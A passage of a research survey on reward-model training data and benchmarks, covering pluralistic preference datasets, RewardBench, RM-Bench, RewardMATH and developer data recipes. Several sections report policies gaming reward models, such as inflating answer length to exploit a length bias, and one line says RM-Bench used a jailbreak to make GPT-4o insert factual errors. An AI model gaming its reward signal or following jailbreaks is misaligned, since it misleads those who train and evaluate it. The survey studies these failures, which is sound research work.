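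*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Community Alignment, then compared the model's answers with national cultural profiles from a separate survey. The match improved moderately for India but not for Brazil. This mixed result is less surprising given that most of the variation in the original survey was within countries.

The PLURAL dataset starts from the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries. For each person, language models wrote realistic dilemmas, each with one response that followed the person's stated values and another that opposed them. Every pair therefore contains the missing contrast in values, but nobody compared the responses, so the labels depend on how well the models interpreted the survey answers. Training on PLURAL reduced the error against the national profiles by 16% to 28% in the five countries tested. But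 training can lose differences that the pool contains, since the adapted models retained only about 18% of the variation between countries after DPO, compared with 30% after supervised fine-tuning.

### Whose preferences win in a wider pool

Even if a pool contains everyone's favourite answer, an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that when groups disagree, the top-ranked answer can depend on how often the other answers appear. In their example, two groups of equal size value three answers as follows.

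| Response | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first two responses are equally common in the pool. Training ranks the second response highest when the third makes up 2% of the samples, but ranks the first highest when the third makes up 4%. Nobody's preferences have changed, and neither group likes the third response best.

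The flip happens because the first two responses are almost tied in direct comparisons, with the second winning 50.2% of the time. The first wins 57% of its comparisons with the third response, while the second wins only 52%, so adding comparisons with the third favours the first. The Bradley-Terry model fits each group exactly but not the two combined. Shirali and colleagues derive the result for DPO and note that it extends to RLHF.

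Negatively correlated sampling changes these frequencies, so it can also change whose preferences prevail. Community Alignment and PRISM both record which annotator made each choice, which lets developers train separate reward models for different groups instead of one for everyone.

### Testing reward models on different preferences

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether existing reward models adjust their scores when the user wants something different. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four responses that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt for which that response is the most suitable of the four. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt calls for a terse legal definition and another calls for a casual explanation for a workshop with teenagers.

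Each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the others, so a reward model gets no advantage from always favouring the same style. A model that ignored the prompt would score 50% on pairs and 25% when choosing the best of four. Among the 24 reward models tested, the highest scores were 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on best-of-four selection. The model with the best pairwise score gave the same ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt only 58% of the time.

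RMGAP uses synthetic English text and varies style rather than cultural values. Its prompts also make the user's preference clear, which real users' prompts often don't. The low scores would be consistent with training pools in which one style usually won, but the benchmark doesn't control the reward models' training data, so it can't establish the cause.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on preferences specific to individual users. General reward models scored between 48.5% and 75% across three areas: art and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. A 7-billion-parameter model outscored a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three, so a larger model alone doesn't solve the problem.

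## Benchmark evidence: high accuracy on obvious pairs, low accuracy on subtle ones

A reward model's benchmark score depends on which responses the benchmark's builders paired. Suppose 90% of the test pairs are obvious and a reward model orders 99% of them correctly, while the other 10% are subtle and it does no better than guessing. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 50%, or 94.1%. A model that did equally well on the obvious pairs but got 80% of the subtle ones right would score 97.1%, only three points more. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds, the two models would score 74.5% and 89.5%, a gap of 15 points.

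### Obvious and subtle pairs in RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 pairs in four main sections. Many pairs in the Chat section compare a response from a strong model with one from a much weaker model, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B. In Chat Hard, many rejected answers resemble the chosen ones in style but respond to a slightly different prompt. The table shows results for three of the best reward models of the time.

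| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 96.9% | 76.8% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 96.9% | 57.2% |

Chat Hard contains different kinds of pairs, so a model's average score can hide large differences between them. Starling averaged 57.2%, but it got 91.0% of one group of ordinary comparisons right and only 31.3% of the pairs whose rejected answer had been written for a similar prompt, far worse than guessing.

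Pairs that differ by only a few words aren't always hard. In RewardBench's code pairs, the correct and the buggy program often differ by one or two tokens. ArmoRM still scored 97.3% on the Reasoning section, half of which is code, so it must have ordered at least 94.6% of the code pairs correctly.

### A mathematics test with a giveaway in the style

The other half of the Reasoning section consists of 447 mathematics pairs, each with a correct solution written by a person and a wrong one written by GPT-4. The correct solution is usually shorter. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that it also often puts its final result in a box, while the wrong one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore pick many correct solutions without checking any mathematics. Accuracy on this subset passed 95%, and *AceMath* (2024) suggests that the difference in style may partly explain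 it.

Across RewardBench as a whole, length is a weak predictor of which response is preferred. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a rule based only on length scored 44.1%, so the opposite rule would score about 56%.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, built RewardMATH so that writing style would not give away the correct solution. GPT-4 rewrote each correct solution to read like a model's work, and the researchers added nine wrong solutions per problem. According to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), the wrong solutions came from 14 models. A reward model succeeds on a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine wrong ones. Most reward models scored around 30% or lower.

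The fall from 95% to 30% overstates how much harder the pairs became, because going from two candidates to ten lowers chance accuracy from 50% to 10%. If the scores of correct and wrong solutions follow bell curves of equal width, a reward model that ranks the correct solution first among ten candidates 30% of the time would win about 73% of one-on-one comparisons. By this estimate, the new solutions account for about 22 points of the fall and the new format for the other 43. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) kept chance accuracy at 50% by pairing each of the 483 correct solutions with only one of the nine wrong ones.

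The ranking of reward models also changed, which a change of baseline can't explain. The project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* gives the example of a small Pythia-based model that was among the best on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, but on RewardMATH scored below the model that had come last on RewardBench. Most language-model judges scored near zero because they gave all ten solutions the same rating, and a tie counted as a failure.

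### RM-Bench: subtle errors in three styles

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) extended style matching to chat, mathematics, code and safety. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both responses. For chat, they used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to override a model's training, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one right and one wrong answer.

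GPT-4o then produced each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of one response with each version of the other gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Chosen: detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
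| Chosen: detailed, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A reward model that only favours the more elaborate style scores near zero on the hard comparisons and near 100% on the easy ones.

One prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a correct one-sentence answer 4.48 points. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score by 0.01 to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

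The best reward model in the 2024 tests, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard comparisons in mathematics and code it scored only 28.4% and 30.7%, which means it usually preferred the response with the more elaborate style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a DPO model, scored higher on hard comparisons (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%). A high score on hard comparisons can therefore come from a preference for plain, short answers as well as from attention to content, and all three scores are needed to distinguish the two.

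RM-Bench contains obvious pairs too, especially in safety, where Skywork's average accuracy was 95.7%, compared with 54.5% in code. Most safety pairs differ greatly because one response refuses and the other answers. For harmful requests, the rejected response also came from a different model, an uncensored version of Llama. Style isn't perfectly matched either. In chat, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed right ones 351, so even some "normal" comparisons slightly favour a reward model that prefers shorter text.

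### Scores on RM-Bench in 2026

Reward models have since largely solved RM-Bench. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists the scores of recent models and adds a new model, Gemma 2 9B trained in the ordinary way on an earlier Skywork dataset. The first row below repeats the 2024 result.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
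| Gemma 2 9B, earlier Skywork data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The easy scores span about 10 points and the hard scores 51, so a benchmark with only easy comparisons would have shown little of the progress. The Gemma result indicates that the weakness persists when developers train on the older data. The debiasing method in *Patterning in Practice* raised that model's hard score to 52.6% but lowered its easy score to 82.0%. Both changes would be expected if the model had come to rely less on style, which had helped it on the easy comparisons.

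The improvement also shows up on JudgeBench, which tests judges on difficult questions. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 80.0% for the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model, while Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 62.9% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

Gains on the original RewardBench had been less informative. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring above 90% on RewardBench didn't consistently do better on other benchmarks than those scoring about 80%. Of the 20 highest-scoring models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. One Gemma-based model with 27 billion parameters scored 95.0% on RewardBench and averaged 67.0% on six newer tests, while the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 85.2% and averaged 68.6%.

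Overfitting to familiar test formats may explain part of this. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues rewrote benchmark inputs in ways that shouldn't change which response is better, and the accuracy of leading reward models fell substantially, in some cases to well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop on Chat Hard.

### RewardBench 2: four candidates per prompt

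Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be a harder test, with prompts that developers hadn't already used elsewhere. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. Twenty models wrote most of the responses, and people wrote some. In five of the six areas, a reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of the drop again comes from the format, because picking the best of four responses is harder than picking the better of two. *CLM-as-a-Judge* tested a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters both ways on RewardBench 2. The model got 95.0% of pairs right but only 87.6% of the four-way choices, close to the 88% that the bell-curve assumption predicts. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B fell from 95.1% on RewardBench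 to 76.5% on RewardBench 2. Under the same assumption, 76.5% on four candidates corresponds to just under 90% on pairs, so more than half of its fall may come from the format and the rest from harder responses.

Scores also differ widely between areas, which the average does not show. The table shows the model that led Malik and colleagues' overall ranking, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and INF-ORM.

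| Area | What makes a response wrong | Skywork-V2 | INF-ORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | It answers a slightly altered prompt | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Safety | It complies or refuses when it shouldn't | 96.7% | 96.4% |
| Factuality | It contains a factual error | 84.6% | 74.1% |
| Mathematics | The result is wrong | 77.6% | 69.9% |
| Precise instructions | It breaks a rule such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% | 41.9% |

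By 2026 the best overall score had hardly changed. *Skill-RM* presents a language-model judge that uses written evaluation guidelines, and reports 85.0% for the version built on Qwen3.5-27B, compared with 84.1% for the Skywork model.

### Equally good answers with unequal scores

The sixth area of RewardBench 2, Ties, has several right answers per prompt. "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven. The Ties score depends partly on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and partly on whether the margin between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. Skywork-V2 beat LMUnit, a language-model judge, overall, but scored 81.2% on Ties to LMUnit's 90.6%.

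Ordinary accuracy can't detect this problem because it is measured only on pairs in which one response is better. *Discretizing Reward Models* therefore proposes two measures. Discriminative ability is the share of unequal pairs that a reward model orders correctly, and specificity is the share of equally good pairs that it scores the same. For both measures, score gaps below some tolerance can count as ties.

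The paper's example asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. An early Skywork model gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, −1.3 points and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, got −18.8. The model correctly ordered eleven of the twelve possible pairs of a right and a wrong name, for an accuracy of 92%. But with gaps of up to 3 points counted as ties, its specificity was only 25%.

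A reward model can have perfect accuracy and still be oversensitive to irrelevant features. Suppose each step up in true quality adds one point to the score, and an irrelevant feature adds or subtracts less than half a point. A better response then always outscores a worse one. But two right answers might score 1.45 and 0.55, and a wrong one 0.45. In reinforcement learning, the policy would gain 0.90 points by adopting the irrelevant feature, but only 0.10 by replacing the wrong answer with the lower-scoring right one.

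If the irrelevant feature's effect is spread evenly over its range, treating small gaps as ties can raise the average of discriminative ability and specificity to at most 5/6, at a tolerance of two-thirds of a point. Grouping the scores into levels can raise the average to 1 if the boundaries fall between the true levels of quality.

To find the groups, *Discretizing Reward Models* scores each response several times with random parts of the network switched off. The variation shows how uncertain each score is, and responses with scores too close to separate get the same reward. Across tests of instruction following and mathematics, policies trained on the grouped scores were never significantly worse than those trained on the raw scores, and often much better. But grouping can erase small real differences, and on the Ties data it somewhat reduced the model's ability to tell better responses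 from worse ones.

### Errors made on request

Benchmark builders often get subtle errors in large numbers by asking a model to make them, which produces another narrow pool of responses. An error inserted on request may be easier to spot than one made by a model that doesn't know the answer, because the rest of the response may still fit the correct answer. Builders also choose the kinds of error, so a reward model can score well without being able to detect other kinds.

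RewardBench 2's results by area fit this concern. Reward models scored highest on Focus, where every wrong response comes from an altered prompt. They scored much lower on mathematics and precise instructions, where the wrong responses come from models that tried to answer and made mistakes. But the areas also demand different skills. For example, checking a response for a forbidden letter is hard for a language model no matter who wrote it.

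JudgeBench's pairs are responses generated by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, the Skywork-V2 model scored 92.3% on RM-Bench and 76.4% on JudgeBench. Again, harder questions could explain the gap as easily as more natural mistakes. A direct test would use the same questions to compare errors a model was asked to make with errors it made naturally. The two benchmarks also rank judges differently. The Skill-RM judge built on a 122-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 27-billion-parameter version on JudgeBench (85.2% to 82.1%) but lower on RM-Bench (84.2% to 91.5%).

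A benchmark also tests only the features its builders vary. RM-Bench varies content independently of length and Markdown formatting, so a reward model could score 96% on it while still preferring confident or flattering answers. Its wrong answers come mostly from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but a reward model has to detect the mistakes of the policy it is used to train.

### Predicting best-of-N selection

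Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to test how well benchmark scores predict practical results. Each model picked the best of 16 answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven sets of tasks. The average quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. Scores on the benchmark's factuality section predicted the results best, and scores on its mathematics section were especially informative about results in mathematics and code.

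Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the original RewardBench in a more artificial way. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each, then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as approximations of it. The rank correlation between an approximation's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 with best-of-N and 0.61 with PPO.

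These correlations may be weaker among reward models trained on different pools. The ten models differed only in random label errors, whereas models trained on different pools can learn different shortcuts. Even among the ten, some models with similar accuracy led to clearly different policies.

Accuracy best predicted best-of-N results on test pairs with a chosen response of middling quality and a worse rejected one. For PPO, it was most predictive when the chosen response was high-quality and the rejected one was middling. Wen and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's stronger optimisation, which pushes the policy's responses towards the top of the quality range. A benchmark full of obvious failures would therefore predict PPO results poorly.

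The source of the test responses mattered less. When Wen and colleagues replaced RewardBench's responses with samples from the policy's starting model, the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose slightly, to 0.65, for PPO. On-policy responses did not clearly improve the test, although they can help in training.

### Predicting policy training

There is less evidence for the other benchmarks. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared RM-Bench scores with the results of PPO training for four reward models, each trained on a different dataset. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Four reward models on three kinds of task give only about twelve data points, too few to establish that RM-Bench is the better predictor. The researchers also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, which might have affected the result.

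Kim and colleagues report that RewardMATH scores correlate strongly with the results of optimised policies, while scores on RewardBench's mathematics pairs show almost no correlation. They attribute this to RewardMATH's closer match in style and its larger number of wrong solutions. As reward models were used to select from more and more candidates, those with high RewardMATH scores also deteriorated less, while some with high RewardBench scores soon began to pick worse answers.

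In the largest set of training runs, Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT using PPO with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a DPO version trained on the same preference data as many of the reward models averaged 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies about as good as the DPO version. The benchmark could be used to identify poor reward models, but beyond a moderate level, its scores did little to predict which model would train the best policy.

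Some of the highest-scoring reward models trained poor policies. These reward models had either started from a different model than the policy, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or learned from prompts unlike those used in PPO. The difference in starting model hurt policy performance most, even though Tulu and Llama Instruct descend from the same pretrained model. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't remove the gap, and other benchmarks didn't predict it either.

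Malik and colleagues call such reward models "off-policy", but they are referring to the model a developer builds the reward model from, not to the candidate responses it learns from. A reward model built from an unrelated model could still learn entirely from the policy's own responses, so the runs don't show that off-policy candidates harm training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model directly.

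## What developers report about their own pools

Developers' reports describe the comparisons used to train their reward models, and often the failures that led them to change their approach. Between 2020 and 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta collected many of their comparisons on responses from their own policies as those policies improved. Several open reward models from 2025 were instead trained on responses from many unrelated models, often reused from public datasets.

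### Collecting from the policy as it improves

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. They drew candidates from the current policy, its starting version, various baselines and the posters' own summaries. Labellers picked the better of two summaries in about 65,000 comparisons. To limit the effect of length, the researchers kept only posts whose human-written summary had 24 to 48 tokens.

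They then tested the reward model on small differences by having labellers improve summaries with minimal edits. The larger reward model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people did (84.1%). When the edit made the summary shorter, however, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people, which suggests that it still favoured longer summaries despite the filter.

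Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected Anthropic's comparisons in three stages.

| Stage | Who wrote the candidates | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial assistant model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, with a reward model usually picking from 16 samples | 52,000 | 2,000 |
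| Online | Policies trained with RLHF, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The later stages added better responses. Bai and colleagues had found that their reward models were less accurate when both responses scored highly, and they suspected this was partly because the data contained too few excellent responses. They often deployed several policies at once, partly because they hoped to collect more varied data.

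The harmlessness data had a different problem. Annotators tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful of two responses, so their conversations became more harmful as they went on. Bai and colleagues considered this useful for exploring bad behaviour but probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour, and they advised other developers to have users choose the better response instead. About 95% of the harmlessness comparisons came from the initial model, so the reward model was trained on few examples of how later policies handled harmful requests.

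The reward model also failed on a test item with human-written responses, in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. The better response admits not knowing, while the worse one gives a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The reward model strongly preferred the worse one. Bai and colleagues suggest that it failed because all its training responses came from models. But the honest response also seems less helpful, so unfamiliar writing may not fully explain the failure.

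For Llama 2 (2023), Meta also kept collecting comparisons on responses from the latest versions of its model, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on responses unlike its training data. It sampled the two responses in each pair from different model variants and at different temperatures to make them more diverse. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta again paired responses from different models and let annotators edit the chosen response. The edited version ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one. An edit can therefore add a pair of responses that differ only in what the annotator corrected.

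### Pairing two outside models

Later datasets relied more on outside models. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a paper on an Nvidia dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) criticise early public datasets such as HH-RLHF for using a few relatively weak models. They generated responses with 17 models, including a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and Nemotron 4 with 340 billion, and always had two different models answer the same prompt. They chose models that were popular in August 2024 and had licences permitting commercial use, and they replaced ChatGPT's turns in the conversations with text from those models.

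Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers preferred human annotators to GPT-4 partly because GPT-4 favours its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. In a pool written by many models, GPT-4 could prefer a response because of which model wrote it.

Annotators had instructions to lean towards the shorter response when two seemed tied, but the responses they preferred were still longer on average. The length difference was smallest in the multilingual part of the dataset. The researchers trained one reward model on that part and another on the English parts, then used each to train the same starting policy, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

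| | English data | Multilingual data |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length of preferred answers | 9% to 19% | 4% |
| Reward model on RM-Bench, easy | 92.1% | 86.5% |
| Reward model on RM-Bench, hard | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| Policy's average answer on Arena Hard (3,020 characters before training) | 10,203 characters | 2,946 characters |
| Policy's score on Arena Hard (62.4 before training) | 87.0 | 69.8 |

Preferred answers in the English data averaged about 1,800 to 2,300 characters. The policy's answers became more than four times as long, so the reward model was scoring text far outside its usual length range. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy exploited the preference for length in the English data, though they also point out that a thorough answer may help a beginner. The Arena Hard score rose by nearly 25 points, but a judge biased toward long answers could have produced some of that gain.

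The preferred multilingual answers contained more than three times as many headings as the others but only 7% more list items. On Arena Hard, the policy trained with the multilingual reward model used about twice as many headings as before but fewer list items. The researchers advise dataset builders to check how such features are distributed.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the two parts of the dataset also differ in their prompts and in the company that supplied the annotators. Reinforcement learning also ran for 430 steps with the English reward model and 90 with the multilingual one, although the shorter run used a higher learning rate. The choice of generators is less likely to explain the difference, since both parts drew on the same group of 17 models.

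### Selecting from public pairs

Developers can also assemble a pool without generating any responses. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained their main models on 26 million of them. They first tried generating new responses to the collected prompts but lacked the resources to do so at that scale. They also wanted to show that existing pairs contained useful information that earlier developers had not extracted.

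The researchers tested the current reward model on a trusted set of pairs that people had labelled. For each pair the model misordered, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unlabelled pool. For each pair it ordered correctly, they retrieved fewer the more confident it was, with up to four at 60% confidence and one at 95%. Language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The researchers repeated this process eight times.

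Retrieval matched pairs by their prompts and by a description that included the qualities a good answer should have, so it could find more comparisons about, for example, factual accuracy in history, but only if the public datasets already contained them. Late in the project, Liu and colleagues concluded that they might have done better to have language models describe how the two responses differ and to prioritise pairs on that basis. They left this for future work because of its cost.

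For most of the data, automatic checks replaced human labelling. One check kept a pair's label if it matched the current reward model's prediction, and language models relabelled the other pairs. A separate check used a reward model trained only on human-verified labels. For an experimental version, the researchers also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added the pairs back, which raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. They didn't check the reversed pairs thoroughly and warn that some of the labels may be wrong.

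In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small starting set. In a smaller test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points, while those who also had written criteria, search engines and language models raised it by 3.2 points. The public pairs evidently contained useful differences that people had trouble judging unaided.

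### Removing disputed pairs

Quality control can narrow a pool by removing pairs that annotators disagree about. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. They treated such disagreement as a sign that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important.

Liu and colleagues prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that annotators couldn't decide. Some of the discarded pairs were of little use for training, such as two requests for clarification that differed only in phrasing. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their structured guidelines may miss minority preferences. They estimate that 74% of the pairs had low controversy and that more than 95% were in English.

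These filters probably make the labels more consistent, but they also remove evidence about how people's preferences differ. Community Alignment instead includes many people's judgments of the same responses for some prompts.

### Making the rejected answer harder to spot

Developers can also change how well the rejected response is written. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a reward model on 82,000 pairs. About 46,000 came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the team built the remaining 36,000 or so itself. In the pairs it built, the chosen response was a good answer from a weaker model and the rejected response was a bad answer from a stronger one.

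The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each prompt to be slightly off-topic. A newer version, DeepSeek-V3-0324, answered the rewritten prompt, and the researchers used its answer as the rejected response to the original prompt. The older version supplied the chosen response. The researchers write that without a bad answer from the newer, stronger model, the pairs would be "too easy for the reward model to distinguish".

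This prevents the reward model from learning that the stronger model's writing is always better. But if all pairs followed this pattern, the reward model could learn the opposite shortcut and penalise the stronger model's habits. The recipe reduces that risk because the generators are versions of one model, and more than half of the pairs have human labels and don't follow the pattern.

The added pairs mainly teach the reward model to detect answers to the wrong question. Many pairs in RewardBench's Chat Hard section are built the same way, and the researchers used RewardBench to select their reward model. The model's Chat Hard score of 89.7% may therefore partly reflect training on this kind of mistake.

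They also tried asking strong models directly for subtly wrong answers. This failed, and they don't explain why. RM-Bench had obtained such answers from GPT-4o.

### Fitting reinforcement learning to the pool

A developer can also restrict reinforcement learning to prompts from the reward model's training data. In the Nemotron-Cascade project, Wang and colleagues did this because they found that prompts outside that data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They also left out mathematics and competitive programming, where automatic checks are more reliable than a reward model. In early experiments, including mathematics prompts had lowered performance on a mathematics competition by 2%.

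Even when policy training reuses the reward model's prompts, the responses can be unfamiliar to the reward model. The policies were Nvidia's own models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and neither is among the generators listed for the reward model's data. During training, some policies reached the length limit before finishing an answer. The reward model usually gave these unfinished answers low scores, which the researchers attribute to the absence of such responses from its training data. The developers welcomed the low scores because they discouraged rambling, but nothing in the preference data guaranteed them.

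For the successor, Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues used HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data, and part of a public dataset of Arena votes at this stage of training. HelpSteer3's builders had filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so the safety data covers situations that HelpSteer3 largely lacks. A generative reward model compared every pair of the policy's 16 answers to a prompt. Yang and colleagues trained this reward model with the HelpSteer3 method, but they don't make clear whether they also trained it on the Arena and safety data.

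### The recipes side by side

| Developer and year | Source of candidates | Pairing rule | Labeller | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Policies, baselines and people | Two summaries of one post | People | Length filter limits the effect of length |
| Anthropic, Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Successive versions of the assistant | Two responses from one or two models | People | Add better responses and keep up with the policy |
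| Meta, Llama 2, 2023 | Variants of the policy | Two variants, varied temperature | People | Diversity and accuracy on new responses |
| Meta, Llama 3, 2024 | Several models and human edits | Two models; edited above chosen above rejected | People | Diversity and a range of strengths |
| Nvidia HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 17 outside models | Two different models | Three to five people | Better and more diverse data that permits commercial use |
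| Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues, 2025 | More than 40 public sources | Existing pairs, some retrieved by similarity to errors | People and language models | Cost, and unused value in public data |
| Nvidia Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues, 2025 (in-house pairs) | Two versions of DeepSeek-V3 | Weaker model's good answer with stronger model's off-topic one | Fixed by construction | Avoid pairs that are too easy |

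### How much the reports can explain

These reports are good evidence of what developers do and which failures they notice, but weak evidence that a particular pool improved a reward model, because developers usually change the candidates, labels and models together. For example, Anthropic's annotators probably improved during the project, which could account for some of the apparent benefit of newer candidates. Bai and colleagues therefore ran another experiment on online training that held dataset size and other settings fixed.

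The base model can matter as much as the data. Liu and colleagues trained two reward models with 8 billion parameters on the same 26 million pairs. The one built on Llama 3.1 scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, while the one built on Qwen3 scored 82.6%. A developer who changed both the pool and the base model could easily credit the wrong one for a change in score. Liu and colleagues' tests of human and automatic labelling are more informative, but they mostly varied the labels and the selection of pairs, so they don't show what would have happened if other models had written the responses.

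Developers also report more about recipes that worked than about those that failed. The failed attempts to generate new responses for Skywork and to generate subtle errors for Nemotron-Cascade each get only a sentence or so, with no results that would help another developer judge whether to try again.

Less is public about the leading closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't publish which checkpoints generated the candidate responses for their current reward models, how they paired the responses, what they filtered out or how often they collected new comparisons. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, but this doesn't show which responses the specialists were comparing.
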